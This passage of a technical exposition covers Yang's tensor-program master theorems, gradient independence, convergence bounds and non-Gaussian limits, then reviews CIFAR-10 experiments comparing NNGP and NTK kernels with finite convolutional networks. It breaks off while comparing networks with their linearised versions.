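The output is $V\cdot s_2/\sqrt n$. The program starts from $Ux_t$ instead of $x_t$ because the size of all its vectors must grow with the width, while $x_t$ has a fixed size. Running the network on a second sequence $x'$ adds five more lines, with the same $W$, $q$ and $V$. A third step would add another product with $W$. In a tensor program, weight sharing means that a matrix appears in more than one line.

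A convolutional layer needs one vector per pixel and one matrix per filter offset, and all pixels use the same matrices. A graph layer needs one vector per node and one matrix, and aggregation over neighbours is a LinComb. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs, is a Nonlin that combines the same coordinate of several vectors. Attention and layer normalisation require an extended language whose functions can also depend on averages over a vector's entries.

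### The master theorem

Suppose that the input vectors have mean zero and that their entries are independent from one coordinate to the next, though different vectors may be correlated at the same coordinate. Let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be all the G-variables in a program. The master theorem of *Tensor Programs I* is that, with probability 1,

$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi\big(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^1,\dots,Z^M)\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

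where $(Z^1,\dots,Z^M)$ is jointly Gaussian. In such averages, one unit's values across all the lines behave like a single draw from an $M$-dimensional Gaussian, and the $n$ units behave like $n$ independent draws.

The program determines the covariance of this Gaussian. Two input vectors have the covariance with which we drew them. A LinComb expands linearly. For two products $Wh$ and $W'h'$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z^{Wh},Z^{W'h'}\big)=\begin{cases}w\,\mathbb E\big[Z^hZ^{h'}\big]&\text{if } W \text{ and } W' \text{ are the same matrix},\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

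where $Z^h$ is the function that defines $h$, applied to the Gaussian variables of earlier lines. A product and an input vector also have covariance zero.

For the two-step network, the covariance between the values of $z_2$ for sequences $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of $w\,\mathbb E[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_1')]$ from the products with $W$, $u\,x_2\cdot x_2'$ from the inputs, and $b$ from the shared bias. This is the recurrent recursion derived earlier. With the states fixed, the outputs $V\cdot s_2/\sqrt n$ and $V\cdot s_2'/\sqrt n$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $s_2\cdot s_2'/n$. By the theorem, with $\psi$ chosen as a product, this covariance converges to a constant, so the outputs form a Gaussian process in the limit.

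The functions $\sigma$ and $\psi$ only have to stay below $e^{C\|x\|^{2-\epsilon}+c}$ for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\epsilon$, and do not have to be smooth. This allows the exponential activation, which Matthews and colleagues' theorem excludes. The rules always give a formula for the covariance, but the formula can be hard to evaluate, as it is for gated networks.

### Conditioning on earlier lines

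The proof is by induction through the program, with a technique that Bolthausen first used in 2012 for a model of disordered magnets. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) presents the central step particularly clearly.

Suppose $W$ has already appeared in $k$ lines, $g_i=Wh_i$, and the next line is $g=Wh$. Hold all the earlier lines fixed. This also fixes $h$, which we can split into a combination of the earlier vectors and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to all of them:

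$$h=\alpha_1h_1+\dots+\alpha_kh_k+r,\qquad Wh=\alpha_1g_1+\dots+\alpha_kg_k+Wr .$$

The $g_i$ are already fixed, but the last term adds new randomness because a Gaussian matrix acts independently on perpendicular directions. Given the earlier lines, the entries of $Wr$ are independent Gaussians with variance $w\|r\|^2/n$.

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend only on inner products such as $h_i\cdot h_j/n$. These are averages over coordinates, so by the induction hypothesis they converge to constants. In the limit, each entry of $g$ is a fixed combination of earlier Gaussian entries plus fresh noise, so it is jointly Gaussian with them. Since $r$ is perpendicular to $h_i$, the covariance between $g$ and $g_i$ is the limit of $w\,h\cdot h_i/n$, as the rule requires. The covariance rule captures the whole effect of reusing $W$ on later lines.

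If $h$ lies almost entirely in the span of the earlier vectors, the remainder nearly vanishes and the coefficients can be unstable. The original version of the theorem needed an extra assumption to exclude this case, but *Tensor Programs I* proved that the assumption was unnecessary.

### Transposes and gradient independence

To compute gradients, a program also needs products with $W^\top$. Let $\delta_t$ again be $\sqrt n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $z_t$. The backward pass of the two-step network is

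$$\delta_2=V\odot\sigma'(z_2),\qquad e=W^\top\delta_2,\qquad \delta_1=\sigma'(z_1)\odot e .$$

Once transposes are allowed, a matrix product may no longer look like a fresh Gaussian vector. Let $A$ have independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, and let $y$ be a vector independent of $A$. Then

$$(A^\top Ay)_\alpha=y_\alpha\sum_\beta A_{\beta\alpha}^2+\sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}y_\gamma\sum_\beta A_{\beta\alpha}A_{\beta\gamma}.$$

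The first sum tends to 1, and the remaining terms tend to a Gaussian independent of $y$. So $A^\top Ay$ behaves like $y$ plus noise. With an independent matrix in place of $A^\top$, only the noise would be left.

Researchers nevertheless often calculated gradients as if $W^\top$ in the backward pass were independent of $W$ in the forward pass. This gradient independence assumption is false, but calculations using it had given good predictions since at least 2017, and *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) explained why. The assumption gives the correct NTK if the readout weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. Under these conditions, any term that pairs an entry of $W$ with the same entry in $W^\top$ also contains an unpaired readout weight, so it averages to zero.

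The assumption applies only between the forward and backward passes. Different uses of $W^\top$ within the backward pass remain correlated. In a recurrent network, these correlations produce the backward recursion for $\Pi_{t,t'}$.

Yang also gives a small network for which the assumption fails. All $n$ units of the first layer equal 1. The next layer computes $h=W\mathbf 1$, where the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$, so each entry of $h$ has variance 1. The output is the average of the squares, $\frac1n\sum_\beta h_\beta^2$. The gradient with respect to the first layer, multiplied by $n$, is $2W^\top W\mathbf 1$. By the calculation above, each of its entries behaves like $2(1+S)$, where $S$ is a standard Gaussian, so the mean is 2 and the mean square is 8. Under the independence assumption, the mean would be 0 and the mean square 4, so the computed contribution of the first layer's biases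 to the tangent kernel would be half its true size.

Replacing the plain average with $V\cdot h^2/\sqrt n$, where $V$ is random and the square is entrywise, removes the discrepancy. Global average pooling in a convolutional network also avoids it, because the network averages over pixels and then applies random weights to the channels. The problem arises when a network averages over the units. For such a readout, *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* notes that sending the widths to infinity one at a time gives a different result from sending them together.

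Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, proved a master theorem for any combination of matrices and transposes. It covers networks that use both $W$ and $W^\top$ in the forward pass, as some autoencoders do, and networks that fail the check on the readout. It also gives a second justification for gradient independence by showing that, at infinite width, a random network's activations become independent of its weights in a sense from random matrix theory. Yang tested the method by proving the semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws, two classical results about the eigenvalues of random matrices.

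### From initialisation to training

*Tensor Programs I* and *II* are both about random networks. The first proves that the outputs tend to a Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, and the second proves that the empirical NTK at initialisation tends to a fixed kernel. Neither result shows that the tangent kernel stays fixed during training.

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved this for networks in the NTK parameterisation, covering the same standard architectures. Earlier proofs had bounded the movement of the tangent kernel separately for each architecture. Yang and Littwin instead wrote the entire training run as one program. A gradient step on a single example changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta s^\top$, where $s$ is the vector that $W$ multiplied and $\delta$ is the scaled gradient at the result. If we multiply the new matrix by a vector $y$, we get $Wy$ plus a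 multiple of $\delta$, and the multiple depends on $W$ only through averages such as $s\cdot y/n$. The network after several steps is therefore a longer program in the original matrices. The result is that, in the limit, the step on training example $x_t$ changes the output at any input $x$ by

$$f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)=-\eta\,\ell_t'\,\Theta(x,x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell_t'$ is the derivative of the loss at the current output. This is stochastic gradient descent with a fixed kernel, in ordinary discrete steps.

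The proof needs the general theorem of *Tensor Programs III* because gradient independence no longer holds after the first step. In a network with two hidden layers, a step on the first layer's weights changes that layer's activations in proportion to $W^\top\delta$, up to coordinatewise factors. The next forward pass multiplies this change by $W$. As in the example with $A^\top A$, the result is a multiple of $\delta$ plus noise. The noise averages out at the output, but the multiple of $\delta$ changes the output because $\delta$ contains the readout weights. If $W^\top$ were independent of $W$, training the first layer would have no effect on the output at infinite width.

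The same method works for other kinds of training. Tensor Programs IV applies it to parameterisations with feature learning, and *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to wide networks that start from enlarged, slightly perturbed copies of smaller trained ones.

### Checks on finite networks

In 2019 Yang compared the NNGP kernel with four types of random finite network. These were a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a fully connected ReLU network with batch normalisation. The first three took the two sentences from the recurrent example as input, and the batch-normalised network took 64 CIFAR-10 images in two batches. For each architecture, Yang drew 100 networks at every power of two from 32 to 8,192 units and measured the relative distance between the kernel of their outputs and the limit. In all four cases the distance fell in proportion to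 $1/\sqrt n$. Yang also drew 100,000 simple recurrent networks with 1,000 units each, and the joint distribution of their final outputs for the two sentences matched the predicted Gaussian.

Experiments also matched the predictions for gradients. In 2020 Yang computed the limiting NTK for a recurrent network, a transformer and a batch-normalised network, and it agreed with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* reports a test on an LSTM with 1,000 units, run for 100 steps on zero inputs. Over the last 20 steps, the predicted gradient size was indistinguishable from the measured average on the plot. All of these experiments used untrained networks, so they confirm the kernels at initialisation but do not test predictions of training or test error.

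### How fast networks converge

The master theorem establishes a limit but gives no error at a finite width. In July 2026 Agazzi and colleagues proved a bound for Netsor programs with Lipschitz functions, whose slope is bounded, as it is for ReLU and $\tanh$. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance. This pairs draws from the finite network with draws from the limit as closely as possible and then takes an average distance between partners. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector on line $\ell$, $\bar h^{(\ell)}$ for its infinite-width counterpart and $n_\ell$ for its length, the bound is

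$$\mathcal W_p\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_{\ell},\Big(\tfrac{\bar h^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_{\ell}\right)\le C\sum_{m}\frac1{\sqrt m},$$

where the sum runs over the hidden widths $m$, and $p\ge1$ sets the type of average. If every hidden width is $n$, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and halving the bound takes four times the width. The theorem covers all the lines jointly and allows them to share matrices. A recurrent network is one of the paper's examples, and earlier bounds for fully connected networks do not apply to it.

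The proof splits each matrix product, as above, into fresh noise and a part determined by the earlier lines. It then uses the same noise for the finite network and its limit at every line and tracks the difference between them.

The constant $C$ depends on the inputs, their dimension, the activation functions, $p$ and the program itself, but not on the width. The induction can enlarge $C$ at each line of the program, and the program gets longer with the length of the sequence, the depth of the network and the number of inputs on which we compare the network with its limit. The proof also uses the inverse of the matrix of inner products $h_i\cdot h_j/n$. This matrix is close to singular when two inputs are nearly identical, which can also make $C$ very large. Agazzi and colleagues give no numerical value for $C$, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether 1,000 units are enough for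 a sequence of 100 steps.

Convergence may also be faster than this exponent implies. For fully connected networks, Trevisan had already improved the rate to $1/n$ in 2023, assuming nondegenerate covariances. Agazzi and colleagues estimated rates in simulation by drawing 5,000 random networks at each width and comparing the distribution of their outputs with the limit. The distance fell roughly as $n^{-0.92}$ for a deep fully connected network, $n^{-0.80}$ for a residual network and $n^{-0.58}$ for a recurrent network with five steps. With 5,000 samples, the sampling noise overtakes an error of order $1/n$ at a width of about 70 units. Because this noise does not shrink as the width grows, the fitted exponents probably understate the true rates, and the experiment does not settle whether recurrent networks converge more slowly.

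The bound applies only to the forward pass at initialisation, which uses no transposed weight matrices, so it gives no convergence rate for the NTK or for training.

### Limits that are not Gaussian

All of these theorems fix the program while the width grows, so they do not cover networks whose depth grows with the width, or sequences whose length does. When depth grows in proportion to width, the gradient independence assumption changes some of the expected values needed for the NTK by an amount that does not vanish, according to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022).

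The theorems also require every hidden layer to widen. If the readout weights are Gaussian and we fix the earlier layers, the outputs are Gaussian with a covariance that depends on those layers. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) proved in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* that the outputs are Gaussian overall if and only if this covariance is the same for almost every draw of the earlier layers. Wide layers make it constant, but a bottleneck, a layer that stays narrow while the others widen, leaves it random.

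In a linear network with a bottleneck of $m$ units and output variance 1, for example, the output's fourth moment is $3+6/m$, however wide the other layers are, while a Gaussian with the same variance has a fourth moment of 3. The output's fourth moment is 3.6 with ten bottleneck units and 9 with one, where the output is the product of two independent Gaussians. Pleiss and Cunningham cite earlier work that connects wide networks containing bottlenecks to deep Gaussian processes, in which one Gaussian process takes the outputs of another as its inputs.

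Attention can leave the covariance random in a similar way. An attention head replaces the vector at each position of a sequence with a weighted average over all positions. The weights come from scores, which are inner products between query and key vectors, computed by multiplying the vectors at each position by a query matrix and a key matrix. If the scores are divided by $n$, they tend to constants and the master theorem applies. When the query and key matrices are independent, those constants are zero, so at infinite width the head gives every position equal weight. Practical transformers divide by $\sqrt n$ instead, and the scores stay random at any width. All units in a head share the same scores, so by Pleiss and Cunningham's criterion the output of a finite number of heads is generally not Gaussian. Averaging over many independent heads makes the covariance constant again, which is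 why the number of heads grows in the Gaussian limit for graph attention networks.

Agazzi and colleagues extend their bound to attention only when the scores are divided by $n$, and they note that Yang's theorem used the same scaling. They also cite a 2026 extension of the master theorem to attention with scores divided by $\sqrt n$.

For training, Yang and Littwin also hold the data and training time fixed as the width goes to infinity, so their theorem does not cover datasets or step counts that grow with the width. Practical image classifiers are far from this setting, since a residual network with a few hundred channels may train on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for many thousands of steps.

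## Do convolutional kernels classify images as well as convolutional networks?

Convolutional kernels usually classify images less accurately than convolutional networks that pool over the image. In the main tests, which researchers ran on CIFAR-10 between 2018 and 2020, the kernels were more accurate than fully connected networks, but finite convolutional networks with pooling beat the corresponding kernels, mostly by 2 to 7 percentage points. Without pooling, whether the kernel or the network was more accurate depended on how the researchers trained the network. All of these experiments compared test accuracy, not individual predictions.

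A matched comparison gives the kernel and the network the same architecture, training images and preprocessing, and trains the network under conditions the theory covers. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the NTK's conditions, including an infinitely small learning rate and unlimited training time, which real training only approximates. In practice, matched comparisons train the network with squared loss and a small constant learning rate, and without weight decay, batch normalisation or data augmentation. Many of the best-known accuracy figures come from unmatched comparisons between the best available kernel and some other network.

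### The first tests

Novak and colleagues compared NNGP regression with networks that they trained by stochastic gradient descent. For each type of model they searched over depths, widths and other settings, and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. These are the test errors, in percent:

| Model | NNGP kernel | Network that fits every training label | Network without that requirement |
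|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06 | 45.52 | 44.73 |
| Convolutional, flattened, small learning rate | 32.86 | 33.31 | 22.89 |
| Convolutional, flattened, ReLU, large learning rate | 32.86 | 24.76 | 17.64 |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 22.57 | 14.85 | 15.65 |

Regression without noise reproduces every training label, so it is fairer to compare it with networks that also do so. Among these, the flattened network was about as accurate as its kernel at a small learning rate and far more accurate at a large one. With pooling, the network's error was 14.85% and the kernel's was 22.57%. This gap probably overstates the difference, because it compares the best of many networks with the only pooled kernel that Novak and colleagues evaluated. They did not have the computing resources to evaluate it until after the paper was published.

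In 2019 Arora and colleagues compared the NTK with convolutional networks under more closely matched conditions. They trained networks with 1,024 channels on a squared loss, without batch normalisation, dropout, weight decay or augmentation. They tried three learning rates and reported the best average over three runs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and depth counts all layers, including the readout.

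| Depth | Flattened kernel | Flattened network | Pooled kernel | Pooled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.47 | 59.97 | 70.47 | 63.81 |
| 4 | 65.52 | 60.20 | 75.93 | 80.93 |
| 6 | 66.03 | 64.11 | 76.73 | 83.75 |
| 11 | 65.90 | 69.48 | 77.43 | 82.92 |
| 21 | 64.09 | 75.57 | 77.08 | 83.30 |

The best kernel, with 11 layers and pooling, scored 5.5 points lower than the network with the same architecture. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the kernel regime cannot fully explain why neural networks succeed. At depth 3, the kernels scored higher than the networks, although the flattened network of that depth never fit all its training images.

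Increasing the depth from 3 layers to 21 raised the flattened network's accuracy by almost 16 points but left its kernel's accuracy roughly unchanged. The 21-layer architecture gave the best flattened network but the worst flattened kernel. This counts against the same paper's suggestion that one could choose network architectures by testing their kernels on a small training set. The suggestion looks more promising for pooled networks, because they and their kernels both improved sharply after depth 3 and then levelled off.

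### Stronger kernels

Global average pooling amounts to training on every possible shift of every image, and large shifts that wrap around the border produce unrealistic pictures. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* therefore introduced local average pooling, which allows only shifts of up to $c$ pixels. On a ring of pixels, with $K$ the final array of covariances or tangent kernels, the new kernel is

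$$k_c(x,x')=\frac{1}{(2c+1)^2}\sum_{s=-c}^{c}\sum_{s'=-c}^{c}\sum_p K_{p+s,\,p+s'}(x,x').$$

Setting $c=0$ gives the flattened kernel up to a constant, and a large enough $c$ gives global pooling. On CIFAR-10, the best values of $c$ were 12 and 16. They raised the best NNGP accuracy from 78.5% with global pooling to 80.8%, and the best NTK accuracy from 77.6% to 80.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the best value was 4, perhaps because the garments are already centred.

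The corresponding network layer averages each channel over a $(2c+1) \times (2c+1)$ pixel window. With a suitable $c$, this layer also did better than global pooling in a 10-layer network, so the improvement was not limited to kernels.

The same paper reports 88.9% accuracy with an NNGP kernel computed on preprocessed images. The preprocessing was a fixed convolutional layer whose filters were 2,048 random patches from the training images. Mirrored copies of the training images were also added to the training set. The result equalled the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, but this is not a matched comparison, because the kernel does not correspond to AlexNet's architecture and its filters come from the training data.

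Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, started from a simple and accurate network. Their "Myrtle" architectures contain only 3-by-3 convolutions, ReLUs and 2-by-2 average pooling, with pooling between the convolutions as well as at the end. They computed the NNGP kernels exactly. With 5, 7 and 10 layers, the kernels scored 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5%, while the networks scored 89.8%, 90.2% and 91.2%. The more accurate networks had more accurate kernels, and the gap stayed close to 4 points.

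The comparison matches architectures but not training. The networks used weight decay, momentum and a learning rate that fell in steps, which the kernels lack. The kernels benefited from two refinements that together added about half a point. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of 2,000 test images, the 10-layer kernel fell to 74.5% and the network to 79.9%, widening the gap to 5.4 points.

The highest accuracy in the paper, 89.8%, comes from a different kernel. It replaces the ReLU formula with $e^{\rho-1}$ times the norms of the two inputs, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The two functions are very similar (at $\rho=0.5$, $e^{\rho-1}$ is 0.607 and the ReLU formula gives 0.609), but Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, point out that no finite network corresponds to the new one. An activation function with this kernel for inputs of every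 norm would have to satisfy $\sigma(su)=s\,\sigma(u)$ for all positive $s$, and only ReLU and its close variants do. Shankar and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 test set to tune how much the predictions blend the true labels with labels predicted from the other training images. The blending added about 0.3 points, so the tuning can have inflated the result only slightly.

The best Myrtle network scored 96.0% in 2020 with twice as many channels and heavy augmentation. Kernel regression later reached 91.2% on augmented data, while networks pretrained on much larger image collections have passed 99%. None of these figures measures the effect of infinite width, because the kernels and networks differ in many other ways.

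### Changing one thing at a time

Lee and colleagues investigated which parts of ordinary training make networks behave differently from kernels. They used a fully connected network with 3 layers of width 2,048 and two convolutional networks, each with 8 layers of 512 channels. One convolutional network had a flattened readout and the other used global average pooling. All three networks had ReLU activations. They trained each network in both the standard and the NTK parameterisation.

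The base case used squared error, no regularisation, and a constant learning rate no higher than the critical rate, above which training the linearised network diverges. They then changed one thing, or a few together, and measured test accuracy again. For the kernels, they solved the regression exactly and chose its noise term using validation images.

The ranges below are percentages and cover the two parameterisations. The networks in the two columns of best networks may use a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping, but not ensembling.

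| Architecture | NTK | NNGP | Base network | Best without augmentation | Best with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1–58.3 | 58.6 | 46.2–47.8 | 55.4–55.9 | 67.4–69.4 |
| Flattened | 66.6–66.8 | 66.7 | 56.7–60.7 | 69.0–77.5 | 83.0–85.6 |
| Pooled | 77.0 | 78.0 | 80.3–80.6 | 83.9–84.2 | 86.5–86.7 |

In the base case, both kernels performed better than the fully connected and flattened networks but worse than the pooled network. Tuning, even without augmentation, raised the flattened network's performance above that of both kernels, but it never did so for the fully connected network.

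Learning rates above the critical rate break the correspondence with the kernel even in wide networks. They raised the accuracy of the fully connected and pooled networks by about 1 point in the standard parameterisation and about 2 points in the NTK parameterisation. The flattened network gained about 5 points in the standard parameterisation and almost nothing in the NTK parameterisation.

Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero and away from the initial values around which the linear approximation holds. The noise term in NTK regression instead penalises the distance from the initial weights. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from penalising this distance in real networks, whereas ordinary weight decay typically added 1 or 2 points. Weight decay helped more in the NTK parameterisation, where the weights are larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$,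 so the same penalty constant has a stronger effect. Multiplying each layer's penalty by the layer's width produced the benefit in the standard parameterisation too.

Early stopping ends training before the network fits all its labels. A network stopped early can still be in the kernel regime, since the NTK formula gives the output at any training time. In kernel regression, halving the training time has roughly the same effect as doubling the noise term. But early stopping combined with weight decay raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9% in the NTK parameterisation, well above that of its kernel.

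Whitening preprocesses images by removing correlations between pixels and giving every direction of variation the same variance. Full whitening hurt both kernels and networks, because it also amplifies directions that contain little information. A regularised version, which amplifies them less, raised the pooled NTK from 77.0% to 83.2% and the pooled NNGP kernel from 78.0% to 83.5%. These kernels beat the base network trained on unwhitened images, but networks also gain from whitening, and Lee and colleagues put the remaining gap at 1 to 2 points. Shankar and colleagues had already found that omitting whitening lowered their 5-layer kernel's accuracy by 8.1 points and the network's by only 2.0. Some of the gap in the earlier experiments may therefore be due to preprocessing that suited networks better than kernels.

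Augmentation adds little computation for a network, which can transform each image as it trains. A kernel matrix, however, needs another row and column for every transformed copy. Lee and colleagues avoided the larger matrix by drawing many augmented training sets of the original size, solving a separate regression for each and averaging the predictions. When they also used whitening, the NNGP kernels reached 62.4% accuracy for the fully connected architecture, 73.2% for the flattened one and 84.8% for the pooled one. All three were less accurate than the networks trained with augmentation.

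### How much of the difference is noise?

A trained network still depends on its random initial weights, and kernel regression does not. In the kernel regime, the formula derived earlier for the output at time $t$ gives, at the end of training,

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)H^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)H^{-1}u(0)\Big].$$

The first term is the kernel's prediction. The bracket does not depend on the labels and averages to zero over initialisations, so it is noise for image classification. Centring, which subtracts the initial output $f_0$ from the network throughout training, removes it. Averaging $E$ independently initialised networks divides its variance by $E$. Averaging also reduces the effect of the empirical NTK's randomness on the predictions, which centring does not.

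For fully connected networks, noise accounts for nearly the whole gap. Centring raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, and an ensemble of 64 networks reached about 58%, matching the kernels. Ensembles of the flattened network reached about 67% in the standard parameterisation and 71% in the NTK parameterisation, matching or beating the kernels.

Pooled networks have little noise to remove, and centring them added only about 1 point. Ensembles of pooled networks scored 84% to 85%, while the kernels scored 77% and 78%. Averaging pooled networks therefore gives a better classifier than the kernel, and random variation in the initial weights cannot explain the difference.

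Linearised networks help separate the effects of finite width and nonlinear training, because they have a finite width but a constant kernel. Ensembles of linearised networks scored about 58% for the fully connected architecture and 65% for the flattened one, both close to the corresponding infinite-width kernels. So, at least for the flattened architecture, the gains beyond the kernel depend on nonlinear training.

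The test failed for the pooled architecture, where it would have been most useful. After more than 10 million steps, the linearised network still fitted less than 90% of its training images and classified about 70% of the test images correctly. Pooling multiplies the ratio of the tangent kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalues by the number of pixels, 1,024 here, and the smallest eigenvalues set the slowest rates of learning. The nonlinear network trained without this trouble, which suggests that its tangent kernel changed during training.

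### NNGP against NTK

Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP kernel was usually more accurate than the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, even though the NTK reflects training in every layer and not only the last. The differences were often small. When the data were both whitened and augmented, the NNGP kernel led by 1.1 points with pooling and by 2.7 with a flattened readout. On small regression tasks with tabular data, it was ahead less consistently.

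The kernels' ranking also depends on depth and regularisation. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* used the same small noise term for every kernel, and the flattened NTK led by 66.6% to 63.5% at 5 convolutional layers but trailed by 65.5% to 66.8% at 14. Lee and colleagues tuned the noise term separately for each kernel and stress that the comparison is unreliable otherwise.

Lee and colleagues measured the NNGP kernel's advantage but did not derive it from theory. The advantage is less surprising than it seems, because training the lower layers in the kernel regime does not improve the internal representations. Training them only replaces one fixed similarity function with another, and the theory does not guarantee that the new function suits photographs better. The NNGP kernel also needs about half the memory and computation, so Lee and colleagues recommend trying it first.

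### Does a wide network use equivariance?

Equivariance cannot improve the flattened kernel's predictions, but it might still help finite flattened networks. Novak and colleagues found that convolutional networks could do much better than their corresponding kernels, while networks without weight sharing performed about as well as theirs. They conjectured that equivariance explained the difference, but could not separate its effect from other effects of finite width and gradient descent.

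Lee and colleagues tested whether flattened networks make good use of equivariance. They shifted or cropped each test image by a growing number of pixels in a random direction and measured how quickly accuracy fell, averaging over 20 random seeds. If a flattened network uses equivariance well, it should tolerate these changes better than a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't account for the positions of pixels.

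With 512 channels and a small learning rate, the flattened convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as the fully connected network. A flattened network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, and the pooled network was the most robust, as expected from its built-in invariance. Equivariance therefore seems to help a flattened network only far from the kernel regime. But the experiment changed width and weight decay together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

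In the NTK parameterisation, the flattened network's accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of channels and then declined, while the fully connected and pooled networks generally improved as they widened. This fits the same explanation, since widening the flattened network brings it closer to a limit in which weight sharing has no effect.

### Computing cost and precision

A pooled kernel's full array of pixel covariances for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images has about $6\times10^7$ rows and as many columns. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one such kernel in double precision. Shankar and colleagues report about 1,000 GPU hours for their largest kernel. They estimate that 100 augmented copies of every image would make the matrix 10,000 times larger and the regression perhaps a million times slower.

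Rounding errors set another limit. Suppose the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of an $m\times m$ kernel matrix is about $Cm/i^{\alpha}$, as Lee and colleagues observed for the smaller eigenvalues. The smallest is then about $Cm^{1-\alpha}$. If rounding adds independent errors of size $\epsilon$ to the entries, it can shift the eigenvalues by about $\sqrt{2m}\,\epsilon$. For $\alpha>1/2$ the errors overtake the smallest eigenvalue at a training set of size

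$$m^*\approx\left(\frac{C}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}\right)^{2/(2\alpha-1)}.$$

Beyond a certain number of images, the computed kernel matrix may no longer be positive definite, and the regression becomes unstable unless one adds a larger noise term, which discards some of the information in the kernel. The eigenvalues of pooled kernels decay quickly, so these kernels reach the limit at around 10,000 images in 32-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic the predicted limit is around 10 billion. The eigenvalues of fully connected and flattened kernels decay more slowly, and these kernels stay below the limit in 32-bit arithmetic at the size of CIFAR-10.

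For 50,000 images, the 32-bit error is about $4\times10^{-5}$. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* used 32-bit arithmetic with a noise term of $5\times10^{-5}$, only slightly larger than that error. Its results with global pooling were still close to those Lee and colleagues got in double precision, at 77.6% for the NTK and 78.5% for the NNGP kernel. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between pooled kernels and networks.

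### Small training sets

Both problems shrink as the training set gets smaller, and kernels have done best on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) found that a classifier based on the NTK beat both the corresponding finite networks and random forests, a strong standard method, on a collection of small, mostly tabular datasets. Replacing the linear classifier in a transfer-learning system with a convolutional NTK also improved image classification from a few examples per class. Such systems reuse what a network has learned from other images, so this result does not show that the kernel can replace the whole network.

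Part of the NTK's advantage on tabular data came from how the models were tuned. The original protocol used a single split of the data to choose each model's settings. Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 90 datasets using four splits. The NTK's average accuracy was then 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for a plain Gaussian kernel, which has no connection to neural networks. With one split, the figures had been 82.0% and 81.0%, respectively.

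They also trained on 20 random subsets of CIFAR-10 at each size. The table shows the average test accuracy, in percent, for the 5-layer Myrtle architecture and for the 14-layer convolutional NTK from the small-data study.

| Training images | 14-layer NTK | Myrtle kernel | Myrtle network | Myrtle network with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| 160 | 30.5 | 38.6 | 20.4 | 40.0 |
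| 640 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 43.4 | 56.0 |
| 1,280 | 48.9 | 60.5 | 53.3 | 61.9 |

The Myrtle kernel beat the plain network of the same architecture by 18 percentage points with 160 training images and by 7 with 1,280. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the plain network trained badly, because adding batch normalisation put it slightly ahead of the kernel at every training-set size. That comparison is not strictly matched, since the kernel has no batch normalisation. Their 10-layer kernel with the $e^{\rho-1}$ formula did better still, reaching 64.4% accuracy with 1,280 images, but they did not test a 10-layer network on these subsets.

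## Why do trained convolutional networks depart from their kernels?

Trained convolutional networks depart from their kernels because training changes the tangent kernel, which the theory assumes is fixed. Test accuracy is only indirect evidence of this change. A direct test compares the outputs of a network and its linearised version throughout training, or measures how much the kernel changes.

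### Networks against their linearised versions

A network and its linearised version start with the same weights and the same outputs. If both then train on the same batches, any gap between their outputs comes from the nonlinearity. In 2019, Lee, Xiao and colleagues compared the two for a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 photographs of horses and planes. The network's outputs, and even its individual weights, stayed close to the linear prediction. In a harder test, they used a residual network with 1,024 channels and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its outputs and accuracy curves also agreed well with those of the linearised version.

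Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, noted that this residual network seems to have stopped at just under 80% training accuracy, with a gap in test accuracy starting to open near the end. They ran a similar comparison on AlexNet and the older, much smaller LeNet. At LeNet's normal width, its outputs on MNIST diverged immediately from those of the linearised network, but widening the network brought the two closer together. The table gives test accuracy after training, in percent.

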